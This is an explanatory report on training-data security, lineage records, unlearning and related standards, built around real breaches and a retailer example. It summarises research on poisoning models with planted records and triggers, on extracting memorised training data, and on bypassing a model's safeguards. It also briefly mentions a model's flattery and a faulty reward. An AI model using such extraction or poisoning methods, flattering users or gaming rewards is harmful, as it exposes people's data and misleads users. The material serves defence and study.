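Mercor, the data supplier that recruited Katya, has customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attack on Mercor began with LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. On 24 March 2026, someone published two malicious versions of the library that stole passwords and access keys from the machines that installed them. The versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM's maintainers believe the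 attackers got in through Trivy, a tool they used to scan their code for security problems.

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that the intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal data. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have Mercor's data and published samples, which appeared to include workplace messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

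The gang's figures for the amount of data taken vary. The Record found a claim of hundreds of gigabytes on the gang's website, while SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) lists about four terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code. At least seven class actions followed within a month, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). In June, Mercor (2026) published the results of its investigation.

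| Statement | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder downloaded experts' personal data | Mercor | Confirmed |
| The breach affected a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | Mercor | The company's finding, without a number |
| The effect on customers' information was very limited | Mercor | The company's finding, without details |
| The thieves took up to four terabytes | Lapsus$ | Claim |
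| The breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots | People suing Mercor | Allegation, which Mercor disputes |
| The breach exposed customers' datasets and secret projects | Reports circulating online | Unconfirmed |

The second row is less reassuring than it looks, since even 1% of five million people is 50,000. The AI companies were worried about the item in the last row. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations and that a Meta spokesperson confirmed Meta had paused its work with Mercor.

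It is unclear what Meta did next. Mint cites a Wired report that the pause was indefinite, while Teiss's *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* states that Meta has since ended the relationship. Mercor says all frontier labs have increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with Teiss's account if Meta counts as a frontier lab.

Mercor says the break-in had a limited effect on customers because many of them have its experts work on the customers' own platforms. If so, keeping the data there probably did more to protect it than anything Mercor did after the break-in.

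Two simple precautions would also have helped. The first is to fix the exact version of every software component. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software, was unaffected because it does this. A developer can also check each component's hash, as it would for a dataset, although fixed versions delay security updates until someone approves them. The second precaution is to use access keys that expire quickly, because the malicious versions were available for under an hour but the intruder had access for days. Mercor says it now replaces its keys regularly.

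### Meta's recordings of its own staff

No one has reported an outside attacker in Meta's incident. In April 2026 the company announced the Model Capability Initiative, which recorded US employees' keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements. Meta wanted to teach its models ordinary computer skills, such as using dropdown menus (Mathur, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). Staff couldn't opt out at first. When a security engineer asked how the company would protect the data, its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that it was "tightly controlled" (NDTV, *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*).

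In late June, an engineer discovered that anyone at Meta could open some of the employee data collected for an AI training project. The data included full prompts, transcriptions, private conversations and performance data, according to internal documents described in a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. Reuters had reported in May that Meta was storing the recordings unencrypted. Meta paused the programme on 22 June. It rated the incident 2 on a scale where 0 is the worst, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026).

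Meta confirmed the pause and said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data. How reassuring that is depends on how completely Meta records who opens its files. Bosworth later said that a researcher working "downstream" had put a transformed copy of the data in the wrong place, according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. If that is right, strict controls on the original store would not have protected the copy, which had already left it. The copy needed a label carrying the original's access rules, and a lineage record is a natural place to keep one.

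Bosworth also said that the programme had collected too much similar data, and that variety matters far more than volume for training a model. Meta could therefore probably have recorded fewer people, or shorter sessions, without losing much.

It is also unclear whether or how Meta used the data. According to NDTV, a manager said in July that Meta hadn't used it to train its latest models, while Bosworth told staff the same month that it had been more useful than expected. Both could be true, for instance if researchers had only run experiments. A record of training runs would show how the data was used. The programme was still suspended in mid-September, and Meta said it would be voluntary if it returned.

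### Limiting access and copies

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access that a task requires. At the retailer, a rater needs to see one conversation with the names removed. An engineer who looks for suspicious bursts of votes needs pseudonyms and times, but not the conversations. The training program needs the text and its weight in training, but not the pseudonyms.

Separate environments enforce these limits. The retailer could keep raw conversations in one system, remove names and addresses there, and pass only the cleaned text to a second system where researchers work. The second system would have no internet access and no permission to write to company-wide folders. These restrictions would irritate researchers, who often want to try a new tool or share a file, but would make them less likely to copy data to the wrong place by accident.

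Automatic filters miss some personal details, such as names. If 6,000 of the retailer's 30,000 rated conversations contain a phone number and the filter catches 99% of them, the researchers still receive 60 conversations with a phone number. One Meta employee complained that the company had promised "aggressive filtering" of its recordings.

Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk or a misplaced backup. It doesn't stop an intruder who has stolen the key or logged in as an authorised user, and it doesn't protect a copy that a researcher has already decrypted. Training programs also need unencrypted text. The chips with isolated areas that can sign statements about a training run can also keep data encrypted in memory, but the same limits on physical security and size apply.

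Retention limits reduce how much data a thief can steal. If the retailer deletes raw conversations after three months, a thief would find about 90,000 rated ones, compared with 1.8 million after five years without deletion. However, developers may discover poisoning long after they collected the data, and by then the evidence could be gone. One compromise is to keep the cleaned text used in training and delete the raw version early. A court can also override the limit. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September.

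### Federated learning

In federated learning, the data stays with its owners. For example, several hospitals each train a copy of a model on their own patients' records and send only the parameter changes to a central server, which averages them and returns an improved model.

The changes a hospital sends can still reveal its patients' data. For example, a simple layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant. When the layer makes an error, training changes each weight in proportion to the error signal times that weight's input, and changes the constant in proportion to the error signal alone. If a patient's two inputs are 3 and 7 and the error signal is 0.2, the hospital sends 0.6 and 1.4 for the weights and 0.2 for the constant. Anyone who sees these numbers can divide the first two by the third to recover the inputs, 3 and 7.

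*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that training images and text can be recovered from the gradients used to update a model, by searching for inputs that would have produced the same gradients. The experiments used small batches. Recovery is harder with larger models and much harder with larger batches, because the contributions of individual examples mix.

Secure aggregation hides the individual changes. If one hospital's change is 4 and another's is 6, they can agree on a random number, say 50, that the first adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 54 and −44, which reveal only the total, 10, and that is enough to compute the average. Hiding the changes also prevents the server from detecting whether one hospital sent a wildly wrong number to sabotage the model. Even without secure aggregation, the server never receives the records themselves, so each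 hospital has to run its own content checks and keep its own lineage records. Federated learning makes sense for organisations that can't legally pool their data, but the retailer would gain little because its data is already in one place.

### What the trained model can reveal

A model sometimes memorises passages of its training data and repeats them word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries that asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. ChatGPT eventually stopped repeating the word and produced other text, including more than 10,000 distinct passages that the researchers matched to web data. Some contained real people's contact details.

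OpenAI blocked that trick, but newer models also memorise. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its safeguards bypassed, reproduced about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. These models are no longer the latest, and a famous novel is an extreme case because copies and quotations of it are all over the web. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models produced a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once.

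An address that a customer mentions in a single chat is therefore less likely to leak than one in the signature of 40 emails. Data from the last stages of training also deserves extra care. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues recovered substantial amounts of post-training data from open models, including data used in reinforcement learning. Much of it matched the originals in meaning but not word for word, so a search for exact copies would have missed most of it. A developer that keeps its grading examples secret may therefore still reveal some of them by publishing the trained parameters.

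Deduplication and the removal of personal details both help. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. The training software limits how far any one example can push the parameters and adds random noise, so that for any set S of possible models

P(result in S, with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without it) + δ

and the same holds with the two cases swapped. Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 2, including the example can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from that allowance.

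Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, to this standard in 2025 and found no detectable memorisation. Google judged it roughly as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier, which is a large loss of usefulness. The guarantee covered a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, so someone whose details appeared in 50 sequences got far weaker protection.

The retailer could test for memorisation by adding invented customers with made-up phone numbers to a training run. If the trained model assigns those numbers a much higher probability than other random numbers, it has probably memorised real ones too.

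### Lineage records that identify people

A lineage record can be sensitive even if it contains none of the text. If it shows that one account rated eleven answers about pregnancy tests in March, a reader learns a lot without seeing the conversations. But if the retailer removes the account's identifier, it can no longer limit votes per account.

An ordinary hash protects phone numbers even less than email addresses, because a thief doesn't need a list of phone numbers to try. A ten-digit number has at most 10 billion possible values, and a good graphics card can hash them all with SHA-256 within seconds.

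The hash tree with four records has the same weakness. To check record 3, the auditor received 59, the hash of record 4. The toy rule gives 59 if record 4 has the label "good" and 48 if it has the label "bad", so the auditor learns that the label is "good", which the retailer never meant to show.

A salt is a random value that the retailer adds to the data before hashing it. If the retailer stores the salt openly beside the hash, the thief can't use a ready-made table of hashes, but can still try all 10 billion numbers with that salt. To prevent this, the random value has to be secret, and there are two main ways to use a secret value.

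A keyed hash mixes the data with one secret key, K, for all customers:

pseudonym = HMAC(K, phone number)

HMAC is a standard way of combining a key with a hash function. The same phone number always gives the same pseudonym, so the retailer can count one customer's votes.

A commitment uses a new random value, r, for every record:

c = SHA-256(r ‖ record)

The retailer can publish c and keep r and the record private. To prove later what the record contained, it reveals r and the record to an auditor, who recomputes c. Two records with identical contents get different commitments, so a reader of the log can't tell that they match.

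| Value in the log | Can a thief test guesses? | Can the retailer link one person's records? | What happens if the secret leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Yes | Yes | There is no secret |
| Hash with a visible salt for each record | Yes, one record at a time | Only by testing known numbers | There is no secret |
| Keyed hash | No | Yes | A thief can test guesses for every customer |
| Commitment with a secret random value | No | No | A thief can test guesses for that record |

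The retailer needs both. It could use keyed hashes for accounts in its private lineage records, and put commitments to whole records at the bottom of the hash tree whose root it publishes. It could also use zero-knowledge proofs to prove some facts about a record to an auditor without revealing the record, but commitments take far less computation for everyday use.

The team that holds K should be separate from the team that uses the pseudonyms. When engineers find a malicious pseudonym, they can ask the key holders to identify the account and record the reason for the request. This protects customers from a curious engineer, but not from collusion between members of the two teams or from an intruder who gets into both systems. A long history under one pseudonym can also identify someone even without K, because few people buy the same things on the same days. Changing K every month shortens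 that history, but it also hides an attacker who votes a little each month.

### Deletion and permanent logs

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data in many situations, which conflicts with the use of append-only logs, since these are designed to prevent erasure. The simplest way to reduce the conflict is to keep personal data out of the log and store only commitments there.

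The retailer could encrypt each customer's conversations, and the random values for their commitments, with a key used only for that customer. A million 32-byte keys take up 32 megabytes. When a customer asks for deletion, the retailer destroys that customer's key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those on old backup tapes that would be slow to find and edit. The commitments stay in the log, so the hash tree still gives the same root, but without the random values nobody can use them to test a guess about what the customer wrote.

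This works only if every copy of the key is gone and nobody kept a readable copy of the data, such as the one Meta's researcher misplaced. The retailer therefore has to keep keys out of its ordinary backups and use its lineage records to find readable copies.

Account pseudonyms need different treatment because the retailer can't destroy K for one customer without losing it for everyone, and anyone with K and the customer's phone number can recompute the pseudonym. If deletion requests are common, a table that assigns each customer a random pseudonym is better, because the retailer can delete one customer's row.

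Deletion also weakens the log as evidence, because an auditor can then confirm that a record existed and when, but not what it contained. A dishonest developer could delete embarrassing records and blame deletion requests. An attacker could plant false ratings and then use privacy rights to have them erased before anyone investigates. The retailer can log the date and number of deletions, without names, and look into sudden increases. Under the GDPR it normally has up to a month to answer a request, which leaves time to check a suspicious account first. Once the link to a person is gone, the retailer can no longer tell that person which models were trained on their chats.

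The law doesn't clearly say that destroying a key counts as erasure. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, addressed this in its 2018 guidance on blockchains, which are also append-only. It accepted that deleting the secret behind a commitment, keyed hash or encrypted record comes closer to erasure, but didn't say it was equivalent. Encryption that is secure today may also be broken in 20 years, when the encrypted copies could still exist.

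None of this changes a model that has already trained on the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in *Opinion 28/2024* that such a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. Regulators must judge that case by case. A customer whose chat was used to train the March model may therefore have a right that applies to the model itself, but would need evidence about memorisation that only the retailer is well placed to produce.

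## Tracing and undoing a bad update

On 20 June, the retailer learns that someone has been posting false customs rules on a shipping forum. Its data store holds 250 bad records from that forum, and the April and May updates both used them. In early June, the retailer had trained a second model, which drafts emails, on 50,000 answers generated by the May model. It now has to find every model the records affected and decide what to do with each.

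### Finding the affected models

With complete records, the retailer can follow the lineage graph forward with five queries.

1. Find every record that came from the forum, including records credited to another site because deduplication dropped the forum's copy. This returns 235 records under the forum's address and 15 under other addresses.
2. Search the list of items used in each training run for those 250 records. This returns the April and May runs.
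3. Find the models those runs produced, and any later model that started from their parameters.
4. Find all data that those models wrote, scored or selected. This returns the 50,000 answers.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new data until nothing new turns up. This returns the email model.

Each query depends on a different record, and the retailer may not notice that one is missing.

| Missing record | What goes wrong |
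|---|---|
| Sources of dropped duplicates | 15 bad records stay in the training set |
| Items used in each run | Every model trained since the posts appeared is a suspect |
| Starting parameters of each run | A June model trained without the 250 looks clean, although it descends from May's |
| Model that generated each item | The email model looks clean, because none of the 250 is in its training set |

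Reading the email model's data may not fill the last gap, because models can pass on traits through unrelated text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that models can also pass on knowledge of test questions. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that models trained to imitate another model pick up its errors disproportionately.

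An incomplete search can also make the repair fail. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1% of the training data was manipulated, and retraining without 80% of the manipulated items didn't remove the harm. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that the remaining poisoned data puts the trigger back into the new model. The retailer's 15 missed records would be a far smaller share of its data, so they might have no effect, but the retailer would have to test for that.

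### Restoring, retraining or patching

| Remedy | Computation | Likely time | What remains of the bad data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the March model | Almost none | Hours | Nothing, but two months of good training are lost too |
| Repeat April and May without the 250 | Two monthly runs | Days | Nothing, if the search was complete |
| Retrain only the affected part | A tenth of a monthly run, in the example below | Hours | Nothing, if the search was complete |
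| Unlearning | Up to a fifth of a monthly run, at the budget used in one study | Hours | Hard to tell |

The retailer should restore the March model first, because customers are getting false answers now. It can add any policies that have changed since March to the assistant's standing instructions. The email model has no earlier version, so staff will have to write the emails for a while. ETSI similarly suggests that banks plan for manual fraud checks until they can restore a tested checkpoint. It also warns that it is hard to maintain a reliable good state when a model learns continuously.

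Retraining then recovers the good data from April and May. Each month that the problem goes unnoticed adds another run to repeat. Checkpoints saved during the April run would hardly help. If that run used its million records in random order, the first of 250 bad ones would appear after about 1,000,001 / 251 ≈ 4,000 records on average, when the run was 0.4% complete.

Removing the 250 records isn't quite enough for the May run, because that run's data includes user ratings of the April model's answers. A customer who gave a thumbs-up to a false customs rule added a bad record that didn't come from the forum. The retailer doesn't need to discard all the ratings from that period, but it should check the ratings of answers about customs.

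A developer can retrain part of a system separately only if they divided it beforehand. Suppose the retailer splits its data into 20 groups, trains a separate set of added parameters on each, and combines their answers. If it assigned records to groups at random, 250 bad records would almost certainly reach all 20, and it would have to retrain everything. If it kept all records from each source in the same group, it would redo two months of training for one group, which is 2 × 1/20, or a tenth, of a monthly run. Copies credited to other sites could still put bad records in other groups, which would then need retraining too. The retailer would also have to run all 20 sets of parameters every day, each trained on less data.

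### What unlearning has to achieve

Unlearning means adjusting a trained model to remove the influence of certain data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the word should apply only if the result is approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained without that data. One definition reuses the formula for differential privacy but compares the unlearned model with the retrained one.

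Many methods presented as unlearning only make a model stop giving certain answers. A retailer's assistant that refused every customs question would do very well on a test that counts false customs rules, but a retrained assistant would answer those questions correctly. Yoon and colleagues also describe how a model trained on mathematical solutions without permission may stop reproducing them but still use the skill it gained from them.

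Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each one every poisoned record and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The models were an image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews. Typically, 1.5% of the data was poisoned.

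No method removed every kind of poison. The best result came from continuing to train the image classifier on clean data after an attack meant to lower its general accuracy. This raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. The same method usually failed against attacks aimed at particular answers, even though overall accuracy looked fine. Most methods also looked successful on a standard test for whether a model was trained on a record, but a more sensitive test still found traces.

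Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned data moves a model's parameters a long way, in a direction that clean data hardly affects, so more training on clean data doesn't move them back. They checked this only on simple models. The language model was also small by current standards, but there is no good evidence that unlearning poisoned data is easier in larger ones.

### Does unlearned material come back?

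A test by Deeb and Roger (2024) shows whether a method has removed facts from a model or merely hidden them. The tester unlearns a set of facts unrelated to one another, retrains the model on some of them, and asks about the rest. If the rest are gone, the retraining shouldn't help the model recall them. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), Deeb and Roger recovered more than 88% of the supposedly removed knowledge, except for a set of invented birthdays that they had added by fine-tuning, which did not return. The retailer's bad records also arrived through fine-tuning, so it may have a better chance of removing them than the 88% suggests, though a single dataset is weak evidence.

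*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three methods of removing hazardous biology knowledge from a 7-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning the model afterward on 1,600 examples (200 steps of eight) restored nearly all of the lost performance. The paper's own method held up best when the new examples were ordinary encyclopedia text, but not when they were about related subjects. The retailer adds far more than 1,600 examples in a normal month.

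Later training on harmless data can restore material that was removed from a model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this largely to similar syntax in the new data and the removed material, which could be a problem for a retailer whose help pages all follow the same template. A model that resists relearning might also be slow to learn new policies, so *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) tests whether a method can keep removed material out while the model learns new tasks.

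A developer that keeps control of its model can partly solve this problem at low cost by adding the same unlearning adjustment again after fine-tuning. In the Gauss-Newton experiments, doing so still reduced the unwanted knowledge. The retailer could repeat the adjustment after every monthly update and test the model each time. A company that has published its model's parameters can't rely on this, because anyone can fine-tune a copy.

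A checkpoint saved before the model saw the unwanted data can also help. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses one to correct the current model, so the developer keeps what the model learned later. This requires a record of when the model saw the data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) instead trains a fresh model on the outputs of a model that has been through unlearning. The fresh model went through as many training steps as the original, so this saves no training steps over retraining when the developer knows which records are bad. It makes more sense when the developer can suppress a behaviour but can't find the data that caused it.

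For the retailer, unlearning is at best a stopgap while the two runs repeat.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image addresses with captions, shows how little a developer can trace without records of individual items. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that some of these addresses led to child sexual abuse images. Thiel compared image hashes with those of known illegal images, then found more using classifiers and similarity searches. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online*, he found more than 3,000 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed about a third of them.

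LAION, the German non-profit that maintains the dataset, withdrew it at once. On 30 August 2024, it released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed, including the 1,008 that Stanford had found (LAION, 2024). It identified them using lists of links and image hashes supplied by child-protection organisations. Fewer than one in two million of the dataset's links were removed, so random inspection would have found almost none of them.

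Cleaning the LAION-5B list did not change models that had already trained on it. If a developer had named LAION-5B as a source, outsiders could connect the model to the dataset, but they couldn't tell whether the model had trained on a particular image. That depended on whether the image's link still worked when the developer downloaded the data, whether a filter removed the image, and whether the training run sampled it.

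A developer could have answered the question if it had stored a hash of each image and a list of the images used in each training run. Hashes are especially useful because nobody can legally keep the images as evidence. The developer would also need perceptual hashes to find resized copies.

Without such records, the choice was to withdraw a whole model or leave it available. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel called for the withdrawal of "tainted models". One older version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, remained easy to get until Runway ML removed it in the week of LAION's announcement. Removing the official download doesn't recall the copies people already have or the models built from them.

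### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes ordered companies to delete both improperly obtained data and the models built with it. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces this practice to the Cambridge Analytica case over Facebook users' data. In January 2021, the FTC gave the photo app company Everalbum 90 days to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with illegally collected user data. The company reported a year later that it had done so.

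A company can't comply with that wording unless it can trace data forward. If the forum records had been improperly obtained photos, the April and May models would clearly be covered. It is less certain that the email model would be, because it learned only from another model's output. A company with no record of that link wouldn't know to ask its lawyers about it.

The FTC now seems reluctant to order companies to delete data and algorithms. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to review past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. The FTC has since set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* describes this as unusual. In March 2026, commissioner Mark Meador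 said people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, took this as a sign that the remedy could disappear.

Companies may still delete models under pressure. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. A March 2026 settlement with the FTC bars OkCupid from misrepresenting how it collects and shares data, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). In April, Clarifai said it had deleted 3 million photos and the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). To do so, Clarifai had to identify which models it had trained on data received 12 years earlier.

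### Medical changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI get future changes authorised in advance. To do this, a manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) lists three parts of the plan: the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

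For example, a plan might allow a manufacturer to retrain a program that examines skin photos every quarter on new images from the same types of camera, provided the program still passes a fixed test. Adding a new type of camera could fall outside the plan. To show that an update stayed within the plan, the manufacturer needs to know which images the update used and where they came from.

FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced the December 2024 version in August 2025 and is not binding. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission. Predetermined change control plans show no sign of falling out of use, unlike the FTC's deletion orders.

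### How long to keep versions and records

ETSI's 2025 security standard says operators "should" be able to restore a known good state, but doesn't say how many versions to keep. The number follows from the longest delay in discovery that the developer wants to survive, D, and the time between updates, u:

versions to keep = ⌊D / u⌋ + 2

The brackets mean rounding down. The formula counts every version that could contain the bad data, plus the last clean one. In the retailer's case, the discovery came less than two months after the April update, so the retailer needed three versions: March, April and May.

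Past cases suggest how large D should be. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within three days, but took about four months to trace its models' mentions of goblins to a faulty reward. The illegal links in LAION-5B came to light more than a year after the dataset's release in 2022. If the retailer sets D to 24 months, it needs to keep 26 versions. With 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, they would take up 416 gigabytes, which is cheap to store.

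Frequent updates make this harder. A developer that updates every five hours would accumulate about 3,500 versions in two years. It could keep all versions for a week, one a day for the rest of the month, and one a month after that, for a total of about 80. However, restoring an old version may then lose up to an extra month of good training.

Lineage records have to outlast the model versions they describe. A version's record remains relevant while any model descended from that version is in use, and for as long afterward as someone could bring a claim. If the retailer always starts from the previous month's parameters, April's records remain relevant at least until it starts again from a fresh base model.

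| What to keep | How long | Storage for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions, with their instructions and settings | The last 26 | 416 gigabytes |
| Cleaned training text and training code | 26 months, subject to deletion requests | About 100 gigabytes |
| Lineage records and lists of items used | Until the last descendant retires and the time for claims has passed | At most about 12 gigabytes a year |

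Even for the 12 years between OkCupid's transfer and Clarifai's deletion, the lineage records would take up less than 150 gigabytes. The retailer should also keep the 250 bad records where the training programs can't access them, to test whether each later model has learned the false rules again.

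## What current standards and laws require

No EU law currently requires the retailer to keep the item records that let it trace the forum's false customs rules, though several standards recommend keeping some of them. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require similar but less detailed records, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, which a shop's customer-service assistant is unlikely to be.

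### ETSI's report and its reissue

ETSI originally planned to look for possible requirements on "traceability and integrity in the data, associated attributes, information and feedback", and on confidentiality. StandICT.eu, a European catalogue of technical standards, still lists this plan. The published scope of ETSI's *Data Supply Chain Security* (2021) covers integrity and confidentiality but no longer mentions traceability. It also excludes data theft, which is most of what people usually mean by confidentiality. On confidentiality, the document mainly advises limiting access and warns that the parameter changes shared in federated learning can reveal data.

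ETSI doubted that a standard should name particular defences, because they change quickly and often take expertise in AI to use. It ended with five general principles:

- check hashes, and check more thoroughly where the risk is higher
- fine-tune or regularly retrain models on data that the developer has verified or otherwise trusts
- follow ordinary cybersecurity practice, including least privilege
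- keep logs at every stage of processing and deployment
- treat data and models like any other component in a supply chain

The second principle can backfire. ETSI notes that frequent retraining on new data makes a model less dependent on any one poisoned dataset but gives attackers more opportunities. The fourth principle comes closest to traceability, but it doesn't specify what to log. The retailer could follow it by logging "ratings file loaded, 30,000 rows" and still be unable to find one account's votes.

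The report was only advisory. An industry group wrote it, and ETSI states that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of all ETSI members.

In January 2025 ETSI reissued the report as TR 104 048. By then a technical committee, a more official body, had taken over the industry group's work programme (Cadzow, 2025). ETSI added an opening sentence to the scope about security problems in data supply chains, but kept the rest almost word for word and still excluded data theft. Like other ETSI technical reports, it is informative and sets no requirements.

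In a separate report comparing its work with the AI Act, ETSI (2025) lists the original plan, including traceability, as the scope of both versions. Anyone relying on that list would expect more about traceability than the published scope covers. The planned subject of ETSI's 2024 report *Traceability of AI Models* is who owns a model and where it came from, with watermarks as one way to find out, so that report wouldn't help the retailer find the forum posts.

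ETSI TS 104 224, a March 2025 technical specification on making AI systems understandable, is more useful. Developers who follow it must identify each data source, explain its purpose and describe how they verify that it is authentic. For each "processing or data element", they must also provide a way to find out who is liable for correcting errors. Most companies would probably name one responsible team per dataset, because the other requirements deal with whole sources, though a strict reader could apply this one to every record. ETSI "strongly" recommends, but does not require, that developers document how they judged the data's quality.

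### What EN 304 223 demands

In December 2025 ETSI turned an earlier technical specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Adoption doesn't make the standard law, but a company that wants to claim conformity must do everything marked "shall". Provisions marked "should" are recommendations.

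The duties fall on three main roles. A developer creates or adapts a model, a system operator deploys or maintains it, and a data custodian controls permissions over the data and is responsible for its integrity. The retailer has all three roles because it retrains its assistant on data it stores itself.

These provisions bear most directly on training data and feedback:

| Provision | What it covers | Who | Wording |
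|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-3 | An audit trail that includes the management of models, datasets and prompts over their lifetimes | Developers | Shall |
| 5.2.1-2 | Processes and tools to track, authenticate, secure and control versions of assets | All three roles | Shall |
| 5.2.1-4.1 | Checks and cleaning of data, repeated when user feedback or continuous learning leads to a revised model | All three roles | Shall |
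| 5.2.2-3 | Separate environments for development and tuning, with non-public training data kept only there | Developers | Shall |
| 5.2.4-1.1 | Documented sources of training data, including fine-tuning data and human or operational feedback | Developers | Should |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Published hashes for model components that others receive | Developers | Shall |
| 5.2.4-2 | A record of how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it | Developers | Shall |
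| 5.2.4-2.1 | At least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection | Developers | Should |
| 5.3.1-1 | Notice to users of where and how the system uses, accesses and stores their data, including any retraining or human review | Operators | Shall |
| 5.4.1-2 | New security tests for major updates, as if for a new model | Developers | Should |
| 5.4.2-2 | Analysis of logs for unexpected behaviour, including signs of poisoning | Operators | Should |

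The duty to repeat checks after user feedback matters most here, because without it a developer could examine its data carefully before launch and then train on unexamined ratings for years. But ETSI names no method and sets no detection rate, so a filter that misses most poisoned records could comply. The checks also depend on each party's access to the data. If a labelling company sends the retailer only finished labels, the retailer could argue that it had nothing else to check.

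The documentation rules require the retailer to record where its public data came from, but an entry such as "parcel carriers' help pages, crawled in March" would conform. They recommend, but do not require, recording the exact address and time, which the retailer would need to check for the vandalised page. Mentioning feedback as a source is also only recommended.

An assessor might fill part of this gap by applying the broader duty to keep an audit trail of datasets. One assessor could read that duty as requiring a list of the records in every training run, while another could accept a list of file names. A document on assessing conformity, such as ETSI's companion document TS 104 216, needs to settle questions like this.

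The confidentiality rules are firmer. If Meta had adopted the rule on separate environments, the researcher's misplaced copy of employee recordings would clearly have breached it, whether or not anyone opened the copy. The duty to inform users would help people who don't realise that a thumbs-down may add the whole conversation to the training data. It also covers the retailer's support staff, since ETSI counts employees who use a system as end-users.

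The ETSI standard is hard to apply to frequent updates because it doesn't define a "major" update. A developer that releases a checkpoint every five hours makes about 144 small changes in 30 days and might not consider any of them major, even if the model behaves quite differently by the end of the month.

Another provision could lead developers to destroy evidence, because it says they "shall" securely delete "applicable data and configuration details" when they retire a model. If the retailer retired its April model and deleted the list of records used to train it, the retailer could no longer show that the May model had inherited the forum's posts. The word "applicable" probably allows developers to keep lineage records, but stating this explicitly would be safer.

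### What EN 304 223 leaves out

The duty to publish hashes covers models but not datasets. Someone who buys the training data for the retailer's assistant therefore has no right to a hash for checking that the data is intact, as a recipient of the assistant itself would. ETSI doesn't ask for digital signatures on models or datasets, or for a published commitment to the training data.

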